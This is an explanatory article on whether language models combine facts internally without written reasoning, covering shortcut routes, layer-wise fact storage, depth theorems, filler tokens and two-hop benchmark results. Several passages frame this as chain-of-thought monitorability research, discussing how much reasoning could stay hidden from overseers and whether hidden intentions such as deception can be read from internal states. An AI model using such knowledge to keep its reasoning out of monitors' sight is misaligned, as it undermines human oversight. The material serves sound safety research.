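# Latent multi-hop reasoning in language models versus shortcut pathways

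## What it means to combine two facts without writing anything down

In latent multi-hop reasoning, a language model combines two or more facts internally, without writing out the intermediate steps. A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Given "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a capable model may immediately continue with "Yoko Ono". A person would reach this answer by recalling that John Lennon performed the song and that Ono was his wife. It is much harder to tell whether the model also connected the song to Ono through Lennon, because his name is in neither the question nor the answer.

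The example comes from *Hopping Too Late* (2024), by Biran, Gottesman and colleagues. "Imagine" and Yoko Ono appear together in many documents, partly because Ono co-produced the record, so a model trained on those documents may answer correctly because it has learned a direct association between the two names. A model that uses this association, or any other route to the right answer that leaves out Lennon, is taking a shortcut.

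Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, give the problem a compact notation by treating each relation as a function. Performer(Imagine) is John Lennon, and spouse(John Lennon) is Yoko Ono. In general:

r₁(e₁) = e₂ and r₂(e₂) = e₃, so r₂(r₁(e₁)) = e₃

A two-hop question gives e₁, r₁ and r₂ and asks for e₃. The question names the head entity, e₁ (Imagine), but not the bridge entity, e₂ (John Lennon), which links it to the answer entity, e₃ (Yoko Ono). The first hop looks up the bridge from the head, and the second looks up the answer from the bridge. A function returns exactly one value, but some relations have several. Lennon, for example, had two wives. Yang and colleagues use the only value or, where there are several, the best-known one.

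### One pass through the layers

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that first cuts its input into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then go up through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama 3 8B and 80 in Llama 3 70B, two of the models that Biran and colleagues studied. The vector that a token position holds after a given layer is its hidden state. Each layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network (usually abbreviated MLP, for multilayer perceptron), and each part adds its output to what is already there:

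h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

Here h(i, l) is the hidden state of position i after layer l, a is the contribution of attention, and m is the contribution of the MLP. As Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) explain in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, only attention moves information between positions, while the MLP updates each position on its own. Information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones, so at "performer" the network has no information about which song the question means. It could first retrieve Lennon at the token "Imagine". It must produce the answer at "is", the last position, where it converts the top hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

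One trip up the stack is a forward pass, and it produces one next token. Latent reasoning is reasoning that happens inside forward passes, with no intermediate step on the page. (Printing "Yoko Ono" in full takes more than one pass, but the first of them must already have settled on "Yoko".)

The alternative is to let the model write out the intermediate step. A model asked to go step by step may write "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon, whose spouse is Yoko Ono", to use the example from *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), by Balesni, Korbak and Evans. Text like this, written before the answer, is called a chain of thought. Once "John Lennon" is part of the text, its tokens enter the next forward pass at the first layer, and the second hop becomes an ordinary one-hop question with every layer available to answer it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out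 in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that written tokens are the only channel by which information gets from later layers back to earlier ones in a standard transformer.

Without that channel, both lookups have to happen in a single forward pass, and in the right order. Balesni and colleagues describe a case where the order is wrong. Suppose the network stores the fact about the performer in its 20th layer and the fact about the marriage in its 10th. By the time the 20th layer produces Lennon, the pass is already beyond the layer that could have supplied his wife's name.

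### Where a network keeps a single fact

That argument depends on facts being stored in particular layers. The evidence for this is fairly good, though the locations are less clearly defined than the argument implies.

It starts from the arithmetic of the MLP, which multiplies a hidden state x by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function f to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. One can write the result, leaving out minor terms, as a sum:

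MLP(x) = f(x·k₁)v₁ + f(x·k₂)v₂ + f(x·k₃)v₃ + …

Each k is a key and each v a value. When the hidden state resembles a key, the MLP adds the matching value to its output, so it works rather like a lookup table with soft matching. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) described the MLP this way and conjectured that each key responds to some pattern in the input, while its value favours the tokens that tend to follow that pattern. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still uses this description, typically with four times as many key-value pairs as there are numbers in the hidden state.

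A formula can permit storage without models using it to store facts. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for evidence that models do so in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, using a method called causal tracing. They ran a model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded all its hidden states. They then ran it again with random noise added to the vectors for "Space Needle", which lowered the probability of "Seattle". Finally, they repeated the noisy run, restoring one clean hidden state at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the hidden state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to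 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

Meng and colleagues then rewrote a fact by treating one MLP matrix as a memory that returns a value for each key, and solving for the smallest change that would make it return "Paris" for the key "Space Needle". The edited models also gave the new answer when the prompt was rephrased. This is strong evidence that a middle MLP can hold a fact in a usable form, but weaker evidence that the original fact was stored in that layer. The new entry might override an old one kept elsewhere, and Meng and colleagues conjecture that any of the middle MLPs could store a given fact equally well.

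Geva and colleagues studied how a stored fact reaches the output by blocking attention between chosen positions in GPT-2 and GPT-J and observing how the prediction got worse. They describe three steps in completing a one-hop prompt such as "The spouse of John Lennon is". First, early MLPs enrich the hidden state at "Lennon" with many things associated with him. Next, information about the relation, "spouse", reaches the last position. Finally, attention in the upper layers extracts the matching attribute from the enriched hidden state. Some of the knowledge used in this last step is stored in the attention parameters, which often encode mappings from subjects to attributes.

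*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeated these experiments on 17 models. It confirmed the role of early MLPs in the GPT and Llama families, but found that the earliest attention layers contributed more in Qwen models and in a DeepSeek model derived from Qwen. In the Qwen models, restoring attention had a large effect while severing it had almost none, and a blunter test, switching off whole modules, was needed to resolve the conflict. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reproduced the original tracing on Gemma-2-2B and chose layers 3 to 10 to edit. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) instead builds an MLP to hold a given table of pairs, which a transformer could use for recall with some changes to the usual architecture.

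For two-hop questions, the order in which the layers retrieve facts matters most. Models add stored information about a name in their early layers, at the tokens of that name. "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" has no tokens for Lennon. If the model represents him at all, it does so partway through the layers, in the hidden state at "Imagine", so the information about his marriage must be stored in later layers for the model to use it.

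### Four routes to Yoko Ono

Suppose a model correctly completes "The performer of Imagine is" and "The spouse of John Lennon is", and gives the right answer to the combined question without writing anything first. It could have reached that answer in at least four ways.

The model may have made the two lookups in turn, first forming a hidden state that represents Lennon, then using it in later layers to find Ono. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a trained model that behaves this way. The bridge entity can be read from its hidden states by layer 5, which marks the transition between the two hops.

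The model may instead have a stored link between Imagine and Yoko Ono. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) call this a subject-object shortcut in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* The link doesn't depend on the question, so a model that relied on it might answer "Yoko Ono" to almost any question about the song that calls for a person's name.

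A model may also guess the answer from the wording of the relation alone. Few spouses of performers are as famous as Yoko Ono, so a model could favour her name after "the spouse of the performer" whichever song came next. This is called a relation-object shortcut. Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of a model that guesses "United States" after "the country of" because the two so often appear together.

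The last possibility is that the model has memorised the composed fact. Its training text may include a sentence about Yoko Ono, wife of the man who sang Imagine, and the model may have stored "spouse of the performer of" as if it were a single relation. The answer then depends on the relation, unlike in a bare association between two names, but the model still doesn't use Lennon to reach it. Ju, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models*, group this case with the bare association because both arise from text in which the head and answer entities appear together. Such text is common. The two entities occurred together in Wikipedia for more than two thirds of the 3,000 two- to four-hop questions they checked.

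All four routes end in "Yoko Ono", so a correct answer does not show which one the model used. To rule some of them out, Biran and colleagues also gave their models the fragments "The spouse of the performer is" and "The spouse of Imagine is", and discarded the question if either one still produced the right name. The first fragment detects a guess from the wording, and the second detects a link between the song and Ono. Neither detects a memorised composed fact, because a model needs the full question to retrieve that fact, just as it does to make two lookups. Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore kept only questions whose head and answer entities never appeared in the same document in a very large sample of the training text. This filter lowers scores considerably and would exclude the question about Imagine.

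The other remedy is to change the bridge entity inside the network. Suppose that an experimenter replaces the part of the hidden state that stands for John Lennon with the corresponding part for Kurt Cobain, whose wife was Courtney Love, and leaves the question as it was. In idealised form the predictions are these:

| Route | "The spouse of the performer is" | "The spouse of Imagine is" | Full question, with Cobain in place of Lennon inside the network |
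|---|---|---|---|
| Two lookups in turn | some other name | some other name | Courtney Love |
| Link between Imagine and Yoko Ono | some other name | Yoko Ono | Yoko Ono |
| Guess from the wording | Yoko Ono | probably Yoko Ono | Yoko Ono |
| Recall of the composed fact | some other name | some other name | Yoko Ono |

Only the last column distinguishes two lookups from a memorised composition. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) made this kind of swap in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a summary of the work, reports that the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and that the model answered "Sacramento" when the researchers replaced "Texas" with "California" inside the network. One can also make the change in the weights, by editing the stored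 fact about who performed "Imagine". Ju and colleagues reason that the answer should then change if the model composed it from the two facts, but not if it used a shortcut.

If the answer changes to match the swapped bridge, that is strong evidence that the model used the bridge to reach it. An unchanged answer is more ambiguous, because the swap may have missed the relevant hidden states or come at a layer where the second hop had already begun. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues also expect several routes, from shallow word association to real composition, to contribute to the same prediction. In that case, the swap might only make "Courtney Love" somewhat more likely and "Yoko Ono" somewhat less likely.

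Interest in two-hop questions comes largely from AI safety. If models cannot combine even two facts without writing anything down, then an elaborate plan, which needs many more steps, should have to appear in their written reasoning, where people or other programs could read it. Balesni and colleagues chose two-hop questions for that reason. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge limits to this inference, including that some dangerous actions may not take much reasoning.

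## What a fixed stack of layers can compute

A model can chain two lookups in one forward pass only if the second fact is stored in a later layer than the first. How much this limits the model depends on which layers store its facts.

### The order of the facts

Suppose a network has 32 layers and stores each fact in exactly one of them. Layer 8 supplies Yoko Ono's birthplace, Tokyo; layer 12 supplies the performer of "Imagine", John Lennon; and layer 20 supplies Lennon's wife, Ono. The network can find the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" because Lennon appears in the hidden state at layer 12, and layer 20 can then retrieve Ono. It can't find the birthplace of Lennon's spouse, even though it can answer correctly about either fact on its own, because Ono appears only at layer 20, after layer 8 has run.

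Moving all the birthplaces to the top of the stack would let the model answer this question, but other questions need conflicting arrangements. "Who is the boss of Bob's mother?" requires facts about bosses to be above facts about mothers, and "Who is the mother of Bob's boss?" requires the reverse. If the model stores only one copy of each fact, no arrangement works for both questions.

Balesni and colleagues estimate that a model limited only by the order of its facts should still get about half of its two-hop questions right, because if facts lay at random across the layers, the second would come later in about half of all pairs. They treat this as a lower bound, because a model may hold some facts in more than one layer. If we ignore ties, where facts land in the same layer, a second copy of the second fact raises the chance of a usable order from one half to two thirds, and two copies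 of both facts raise it to five sixths. For three hops, with one copy of each fact, the chance is only one in six.

The assumption of an even spread is probably too generous. Geva and colleagues found that even a one-hop lookup finishes only in the upper layers. If the first hop of a two-hop question works the same way, the network retrieves Lennon in a layer above much of what it stores about him. Biran and colleagues corrected some wrong answers by copying a late hidden state into an earlier layer, a method called back-patching. But the order of facts across layers can't be the whole explanation, since Balesni and colleagues also trained invented facts into the right layers and their model still failed to combine them.

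### What composition saves

Storing facts twice takes more memory than storing them once, but far less than memorising every combined answer. Suppose each of 1,000 entities has 20 relations to other entities in the set, which makes 20,000 single facts. Following a second relation from each answer gives 400,000 two-hop facts, and a third hop brings the number to 8 million. Each answer takes about 10 bits to store, because it is one of 1,000 entities.

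| What the network stores | Entries | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Each single fact once | 20,000 | 0.2 million |
| Each single fact twice, enough for two hops | 40,000 | 0.4 million |
| Each single fact three times, enough for three hops | 60,000 | 0.6 million |
| Every two-hop answer | 400,000 | 4 million |
| Every three-hop answer | 8,000,000 | 80 million |

Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, give the general form. For N entities and R relations, memorising all two-hop answers takes N·R²·log₂N bits, while a single table of facts takes N·R·log₂N. A standard transformer can't return to that table after the first lookup, so they expect it to need two copies. (A looped transformer, which passes its output back through the same layers, could manage with one.)

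Johnston and colleagues tested this by measuring how much information small transformers can store. Earlier work had put the limit at about 2 bits per parameter (an adjustable number in the network). They trained models of 250,000 to 15 million parameters on invented profiles of up to 250,000 people, then calculated how many bits each model would have had to store under each scheme. The two-copy scheme fitted the 2-bit limit best for models that answered without a chain of thought, while the results suggested a single copy for models that wrote out the intermediate step.

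This is indirect evidence. Their models reached only about 1.6 bits per parameter on single facts, and their attempts to read the bridge entity from the hidden states failed. They say the fit supports double storage more than it supports the alternatives, but is not conclusive.

Whether a model benefits from composing also depends on how many two-hop facts its training text states. In the example, composition requires 20,000 extra entries for the second copies. If the text states only 5,000 of the 400,000 two-hop facts, memorising those 5,000 takes less memory. Composition saves memory only when the text states more than 20,000 of them, or one in twenty, not counting whatever machinery connects the two lookups. In a large model with spare capacity, even this saving may not favour composition. Training also doesn't always lead to composition when it would save memory. Johnston and colleagues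 managed to "trap" very small models in memorising each two-hop answer separately, although composition would have worked better.

### What the theorems rule out

Several theorems limit what transformers can compose, but their assumptions matter a great deal. The most direct one concerns a single attention layer, with all the facts supplied in the prompt. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, consider a prompt that lists n facts such as "the mother of John is Helen", then n facts such as "Helen is a doctor", and finally asks for the profession of John's mother. The layer has H attention heads, each of which takes its own weighted average over the tokens and returns d numbers of p bits each. Such a layer cannot answer every question of this kind correctly if

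H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n

If the right side exceeds the left by R bits, the layer errs with probability at least R/(3n log₂ n) when the facts and the question are random.

The proof is based on counting bits. Describing the professions of n people, with n possible professions, takes n log₂ n bits. The layer has to summarise that list before it has worked out that John's mother is Helen, because it receives both pieces of information in the same step. In each of the H heads, the list contributes only a weighted sum, which is d numbers long, and one number for the total weight. At p bits per number, the summary holds H(d + 1)p bits. If that is less than n log₂ n, two different lists produce the same summary, and the layer must get at least one person's profession wrong for one of them.

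For a layer with 64 heads that each return 128 numbers at 16 bits, the left side is 132,096. The theorem then gives no bound until the prompt lists about 10,000 facts of each kind. At 20,000 of each, the layer must be wrong at least 18 per cent of the time. Peng and colleagues note that the result does not hold for more than one layer. They also note that much the same proof applies to a single lookup, such as "where was Einstein born?" after a long list of birthplaces, if the answer has to appear at the last token. The obstacle is therefore not specific to composition. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) extends the method to any number of layers by treating each layer as a round of messages, but for a harder task in which every function takes a second input.

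More layers make composition surprisingly cheap when the facts are in the prompt. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, use a task on strings of letters. One hop means taking a letter, finding its previous occurrence, and moving to the letter that followed it there. In "baebcabebdea", one hop from the final "a" leads to "b", and a second hop from that "b" leads to "c". Following k hops appears to take k steps, yet they prove that a transformer with one head per layer can do it with

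L = ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2

layers, where the brackets mean rounding down. The trick is doubling. Once every position holds a pointer to the place one hop away, each position can read the pointer at that place and so obtain a two-hop pointer. The next layer produces four-hop pointers, and so on, with all positions working at once.

Sanford and colleagues trained small transformers on the task, and the results followed the formula closely, with four layers enough for 4 hops, five for 8 and six for 16. They also show that, in networks of limited width, depth must grow at least in proportion to log k. This lower bound rests on an unproven conjecture about how many rounds of communication parallel computers need to distinguish one large ring of points from two rings half the size. The formula gives three layers for two hops, and a hundred layers would be enough for any k below 2⁹⁹.

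Doubling needs a position for each entity along the way, however. A prompt that lists the facts provides one. "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" has no position for Lennon, so the network can't look up his wife there in advance. When the facts are in the weights, the number of layers may have to grow in proportion to the number of hops, and Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, prove a bound of that form. For some sets of relations, k hops require

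L ≥ k/(8pdH)

where d is now the full width of the hidden state. The proof assumes that the choice of entity in the question doesn't affect where the attention heads look. Yao and colleagues find this reasonable, but whether the bound holds without it remains open. In any case the numbers are tiny. For the smallest GPT-2, with 12 heads and a width of 768, the denominator at 16 bits is about 1.2 million, so the theorem demands a second layer only beyond 1.2 million hops.

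Their experiments tell us more about short chains. They trained shallow transformers on facts about 250 invented people with ten relations, using enough data for a 12-layer model to succeed, and tested them on new questions. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Hops | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31 | 96 | 97 | 100 |
| 3 | 13 | 55 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 25 | 38 | 83 | 95 |

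Each extra hop seems to require about one more layer, and three layers were nearly enough for two hops. Yao and colleagues call these experiments preliminary, and a range of two to four hops is too short to show whether the required depth grows in proportion to the number of hops or more slowly.

The broadest limit comes from circuit complexity, which classifies problems by the circuits that can solve them. TC⁰ is the class of problems solvable by circuits whose depth stays constant as the input length n grows, whose size grows no faster than a polynomial in n, and whose gates can take a majority vote among any number of inputs. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) proves that every transformer with a fixed number of layers, and numbers of O(log n) bits, falls within this class when it answers in one pass. In short:

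fixed layers and O(log n) bits of precision ⇒ depth O(1), size polynomial in n

The paper attributes the limit to the design that makes transformers fast to train, since a network that processes all tokens in parallel performs few steps in sequence. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) obtains a similar bound even for numerical precision far higher than models use in practice.

Some chains of lookups probably lie outside TC⁰. Yao and colleagues give the example of five entities whose relations are ways of shuffling them. If TC⁰ is smaller than a class called NC¹, as most theorists believe but nobody has proved, then no fixed number of layers can follow such chains at every length. This limit doesn't apply to two-hop questions, because a fixed number of layers can handle any fixed number of lookups. Peng and colleagues derive related limits from the memory a transformer needs, and say that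 these apply only when the depth of the task exceeds the logarithm of the prompt length, which is about 17 steps for a prompt of 100,000 tokens.

A model with a hundred layers has far more depth than two lookups require. If it fails on two-hop questions, the more likely reasons are that training put the facts in the wrong layers or never connected the lookups.

### Filler tokens

A model that isn't allowed to write out its reasoning can still produce filler tokens before it answers, such as a row of dots or the numbers from one to a hundred. These tokens contain nothing relevant to the question, but the network computes a hidden state for each of them at every layer, which lets it do more computation before answering.

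Filler tokens add only parallel computation. Suppose again that the network produces "Lennon" in layer 20 and stores the fact about his marriage in layer 10. At layer 21, a filler position can read "Lennon" from an earlier position, but its own layer 10 has already run without that information. Adding another thousand dots doesn't help, because each one goes through the same layers in the same order. Writing out "John Lennon" would help, as in any chain of thought, because the name would then be part of the input and available by layer 10.

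Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, define a measure of what filler leaves nearly unchanged. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a model can do without an interpretable intermediate step such as written reasoning. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, refine the definition and give an approximation for a standard transformer with L layers, width d and a text of S tokens:

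depth ≈ L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

The brackets mean rounding up. The logarithms appear because a network can add n numbers in about log₂ n rounds by adding them in pairs. With 80 layers, a width of 8,192 and 8,192 tokens, the depth is 6,560 steps. Doubling the length of the text with filler raises the depth by 1.2 per cent, to 6,640, whereas doubling the layers would double it. Recent models don't seem to have avoided this limit by becoming vastly deeper. According to Sheffield and colleagues, OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of its current frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

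Extra parallel computation can still help. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) placed filler between the question and the answer for two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. On questions such as the last letter of the capital of an Indian state, DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 61 to 70 per cent and Kimi's from 69 to 75. On short systems of equations, where each value depends on the one before, DeepSeek's rose from 31 to 61 per cent. The gain on the equations could come from extra depth, but it could equally come from the model carrying out each step more reliably within the same layers.

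Brauer and colleagues' readings of the hidden states favour the second explanation. They used the logit lens, which converts an intermediate hidden state into token probabilities as if it came from the last layer. In the equations, the intermediate values appeared in the same order of depth with filler as without it, but were spread over more positions. They caution that they made this comparison by eye and on a single task. When the models had to add two atomic numbers, the first number appeared early in the filler, the second later, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the models answered wrongly, both numbers usually appeared but the sum did not.

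They then tried to recover intermediate values without knowing them beforehand. For each question, they collected the 50 most prominent tokens from the filler positions and asked another language model, acting as a judge, what the first had been working on. The better of two judges had the intermediate values in its top two guesses in 82 to 94 per cent of cases, depending on the task and model. Without a judge, the values were among the top two tokens in 35 to 85 per cent of cases.

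The models also used the information stored at the dots. Brauer and colleagues took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, and replaced the stored attention data at 100 dots in one question with the data from the other. The other question's answer typically rose from 96th to 11th place among the model's candidates, and the model gave that answer 13 per cent of the time. These results all come from tasks chosen because their intermediate values are easy to name, and from models with no incentive to hide those values. It is not yet known whether the method could recover something less discrete, such as an intention to deceive.

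## How often models answer two-hop questions when shortcuts are removed

Later work builds on a measurement in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (Press, Zhang and colleagues, 2023; first released in 2022). Each question in the paper's set, Compositional Celebrities, links a celebrity's place or year of birth to a fact about that place or year. One question is who won the Masters golf tournament in the year Justin Bieber was born. To answer directly, a model has to recall the year, 1994, and then the winner.

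Press and colleagues also asked for each fact on its own. The compositionality gap is the share of two-hop questions a model gets wrong among those for which it knows both single facts:

compositionality gap = (both single facts right, two-hop answer wrong) ÷ (both single facts right)

The gap, meaning the share of questions a model gets wrong despite knowing both facts, was about 40 per cent for the GPT-3 models of the time, and it did not shrink as the models grew. Larger models could still answer more questions because they knew both facts for more of them. For example, a small model might know both facts for 500 questions out of 1,000 and answer 300 of those correctly, while a large model might know both facts for 800 and answer 480, which gives both models a gap of 40 per cent.

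Those models are long out of date, and the 60 per cent of questions they answered correctly is only an upper limit on how often they composed two facts. The real rate could be far lower, because most of the questions offered a possible shortcut. In a later check of one public corpus (a large collection of text of the kind used for training), the head and answer entities appeared together for 85.3 per cent of the questions.

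### Building a test without shortcuts

Yang, Kassner and colleagues designed a test called SOCRATES to measure how well models answer two-hop questions when shortcuts are removed. A typical question in its style is "Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born?" The head entity is Johansson, the bridge entity is 1984, and the answer is the United States.

They first chose which relations to combine. A birth year and an Olympic host are both easy to look up, but few writers have reason to connect them, so a model is unlikely to have read the combined fact. Other combinations, such as the spouse of a song's performer, are common in ordinary prose.

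Next they searched about 4.8 billion documents and removed every question whose head and answer entities appeared in the same document. This is a severe test, since Johansson's name and "United States", for instance, must appear together on many pages.

The search can't detect when a model guesses the answer from a question's wording. For example, a model could guess that a Summer Olympics was held in the United States because that country has hosted the most. Yang and colleagues therefore deleted parts of each question and asked the models again. If a model still gave the right answer to something like "In the year, the Summer Olympics were hosted in the country of", they counted the question as guessable and dropped it.

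Latent composability is the share of two-hop questions that a model answers correctly without a chain of thought. The researchers calculated it using only questions for which the model answered both single-hop questions correctly. They also excluded replies that couldn't serve as evidence of latent reasoning, such as those that mentioned the intermediate answer (1984, for instance) before giving the final one.

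With shortcuts removed and no steps written out, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 8.4 per cent on two-hop questions and GPT-4o scored 7.6 per cent, though both were among the most capable models available in 2024. GPT-4o reached 92.8 per cent when it could write out its steps. Yang and colleagues found that latent composability looked about three times as high when the shortcuts were left in.

### What the average hides

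The result depended enormously on the type of bridge entity. Where the bridge was a country, the best models scored over 80 per cent. Where it was a year, they scored about 6 per cent. The overall figure is close to the second of these because nearly all the questions in SOCRATES go through a year:

| Bridge entity | Questions | Share of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 6,975 | 96.4% |
| Country | 166 | 2.3% |
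| Any other type | 91 | 1.3% |
| Total | 7,232 | 100% |

Weighting the score on each type of question by these shares nearly reproduces the headline score. A model that scores 6 per cent on questions that go through years, 80 per cent on those that go through countries and nothing on the rest gets 0.964 × 6 + 0.023 × 80, or about 7.6 per cent overall. This assumes that the later filters remove the same proportion of each type. The same model would have scored 43 per cent if half the questions had gone through countries and half through years. If all of them had gone through countries, it would have scored 80 per cent, and readers would probably have concluded that language models combine facts rather well.

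"About 8 per cent" is a fair summary of how well 2024 models used a year as a bridge. It means little as an estimate of how often they could combine any two facts, because the mix of bridge types depends on which questions survived the filters, not on how often people or programs need each type.

The 80 per cent figure is less precise because it rests on at most 166 questions, and on fewer for any one model once the unknown and guessable ones are removed. Even with all 166, the margin of error would be about 6 points either way. Picking the best models on so small a set also tends to overstate their accuracy. Still, these errors could not plausibly explain the gap between 80 and 6 per cent, so the difference between countries and years is real.

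Its cause is less clear. A person's country can appear in text as a nationality, a home city, a language or a national team, and a model may well attach it to the name in its earliest layers, which would leave most of the network free for the second hop. A birth year usually appears in one place, as a number, and many thousands of other people share it. This explanation fits Geva and colleagues' account of factual recall, in which early layers add stored information about a name, but the accuracy figures can't confirm it.

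### A model whose training text is public

The developers of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o don't publish their training text, so even 4.8 billion public documents are only a stand-in for it. Two names that never appear together in those documents may still appear together in the unpublished text. Yang and colleagues therefore also studied OLMo, a model whose developers release both its training text and its checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training.

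With the full training text, a researcher can establish that the head and answer entities never appeared together in anything the model saw. Checkpoints also show the order in which the model learned to answer the single-fact and combined questions, which no test of a finished model can show. A model that composes two facts has to learn both before it can answer the combined question, whereas one that relies on a direct link could answer it while still failing on one of the parts.

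OLMo succeeded in 13 of 110 cases, or about 12 per cent, which is similar to the scores of much stronger commercial models. Thirteen successes are far too few to compare bridge types. But each is hard to attribute to a remembered link, because a search of the training data found no text that could have taught it. The search looked for exact strings, so it may have missed names written in unusual ways.

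### The same questions with and without written reasoning

In a broader comparison, Balesni and colleagues tested nearly twenty models on questions that Biran and colleagues had collected, such as "Who is the founder of the record label of The Centurians?" They gave each model a random 1,500 of the 71,569 questions. In one prompt they asked for a single noun phrase "without any reasoning", and in another they asked the model to work step by step. GPT-4o judged whether each reply matched the expert answer.

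The researchers counted only questions for which the model could recall both individual facts, and dropped those it could still answer when the head entity or the first relation was missing. They excluded reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o-series, because testers can't always stop them from producing a chain of thought. The models tested ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.5 and included several sizes of Claude, Llama and Qwen.

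The models did better with a chain of thought than without one, and Balesni and colleagues cautiously suggest that the difference may be shrinking as models grow. Their caution is justified because they didn't search any training text for the head and answer entities together. A larger model memorizes more facts, including ones that link the head entity directly to the answer, so its score without a chain of thought could rise even if it were no better at composing facts.

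In their breakdown by question type, many of the models scored zero on most types when they had to answer at once. With a chain of thought, most models except the Qwen 2.5 models had at least some success on half the types or more. The split between countries and years in SOCRATES is similar, and *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* also describes failures that vary by domain and setting. Models seem to learn to answer two-hop questions for some kinds of fact and not for others, so any single percentage is sensitive to the choice of questions.

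### Models of 2025 and 2026

The SOCRATES scores come from models that are now several generations old, and more recent tests give much higher scores. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Ryan Greenblatt built a new set of questions, most of which use a number as the bridge. One is "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. A three-hop question asks for the flower of the Nth state to join the United States, where N is the age at which Pushkin died. The model must work out that Pushkin died at 37, that Nebraska was the 37th state, and that Nebraska's flower is the goldenrod.

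GPT-4, from 2023, correctly answered 9.7 per cent of the two-hop questions and 3.9 per cent of the three-hop ones. The table gives the scores of two models from 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. In the table, "filler" means the numbers from 1 to 300, placed after the question. The last row gives the expected scores if only the order of the facts across the layers mattered.

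| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, no filler | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4, with filler | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, no filler | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 60% | 34% |
| Random order of facts, one copy each | 50% | 17% |

Gemini's scores without filler are very close to the last row. The random-order calculation also gives about 4 per cent on four-hop questions, where Greenblatt found that every model was at or near chance. These matches may well be a coincidence. Opus 4 scored far below the row, so order can't be the only obstacle for that model, and filler raised Gemini's scores above the row even though it adds no layers. A network could produce almost any of these scores if it holds some facts in several layers and sometimes fails to connect facts that are in the right order.

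Greenblatt tried to limit shortcuts by pairing facts that have little to do with each other, though unlike Yang and colleagues he didn't search a corpus for them. Pages that mention both Tesla and radon must be rare compared with pages that mention both "Imagine" and Yoko Ono. Each pattern of question has enough possible answers that always giving the most common one would score below 5 per cent. He also avoided phrases that work as another name for the bridge. For example, "the 17th US president" so often introduces Andrew Johnson that a model may treat it as his name, and would then need only one lookup to answer a question about that president's birthday.

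Gemini's figures may be too high because Google doesn't let users switch off the model's reasoning. Greenblatt tried to prevent reasoning by starting the model's reply for it, limiting the reply to 20 tokens, and marking it wrong if any reasoning came back. Gemini could still have reasoned without his seeing it. He puts the chance that this led to a significant overestimate at a bit under 10 per cent, and points out that Gemini still failed on four-hop questions, which hidden reasoning should have made easy.

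The improvement since GPT-4 is hard to interpret because part of GPT-4's low score could come from not knowing the single facts, which latent composability excludes by design. An older model may not know, for example, who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1943. Greenblatt checked the single facts only with Claude Opus 4.5, which got 99.7 per cent of them right and 96.8 per cent of the full questions when it could reason first. Progress also hasn't been steady, since Opus 4 did better than the newer Opus 4.5.

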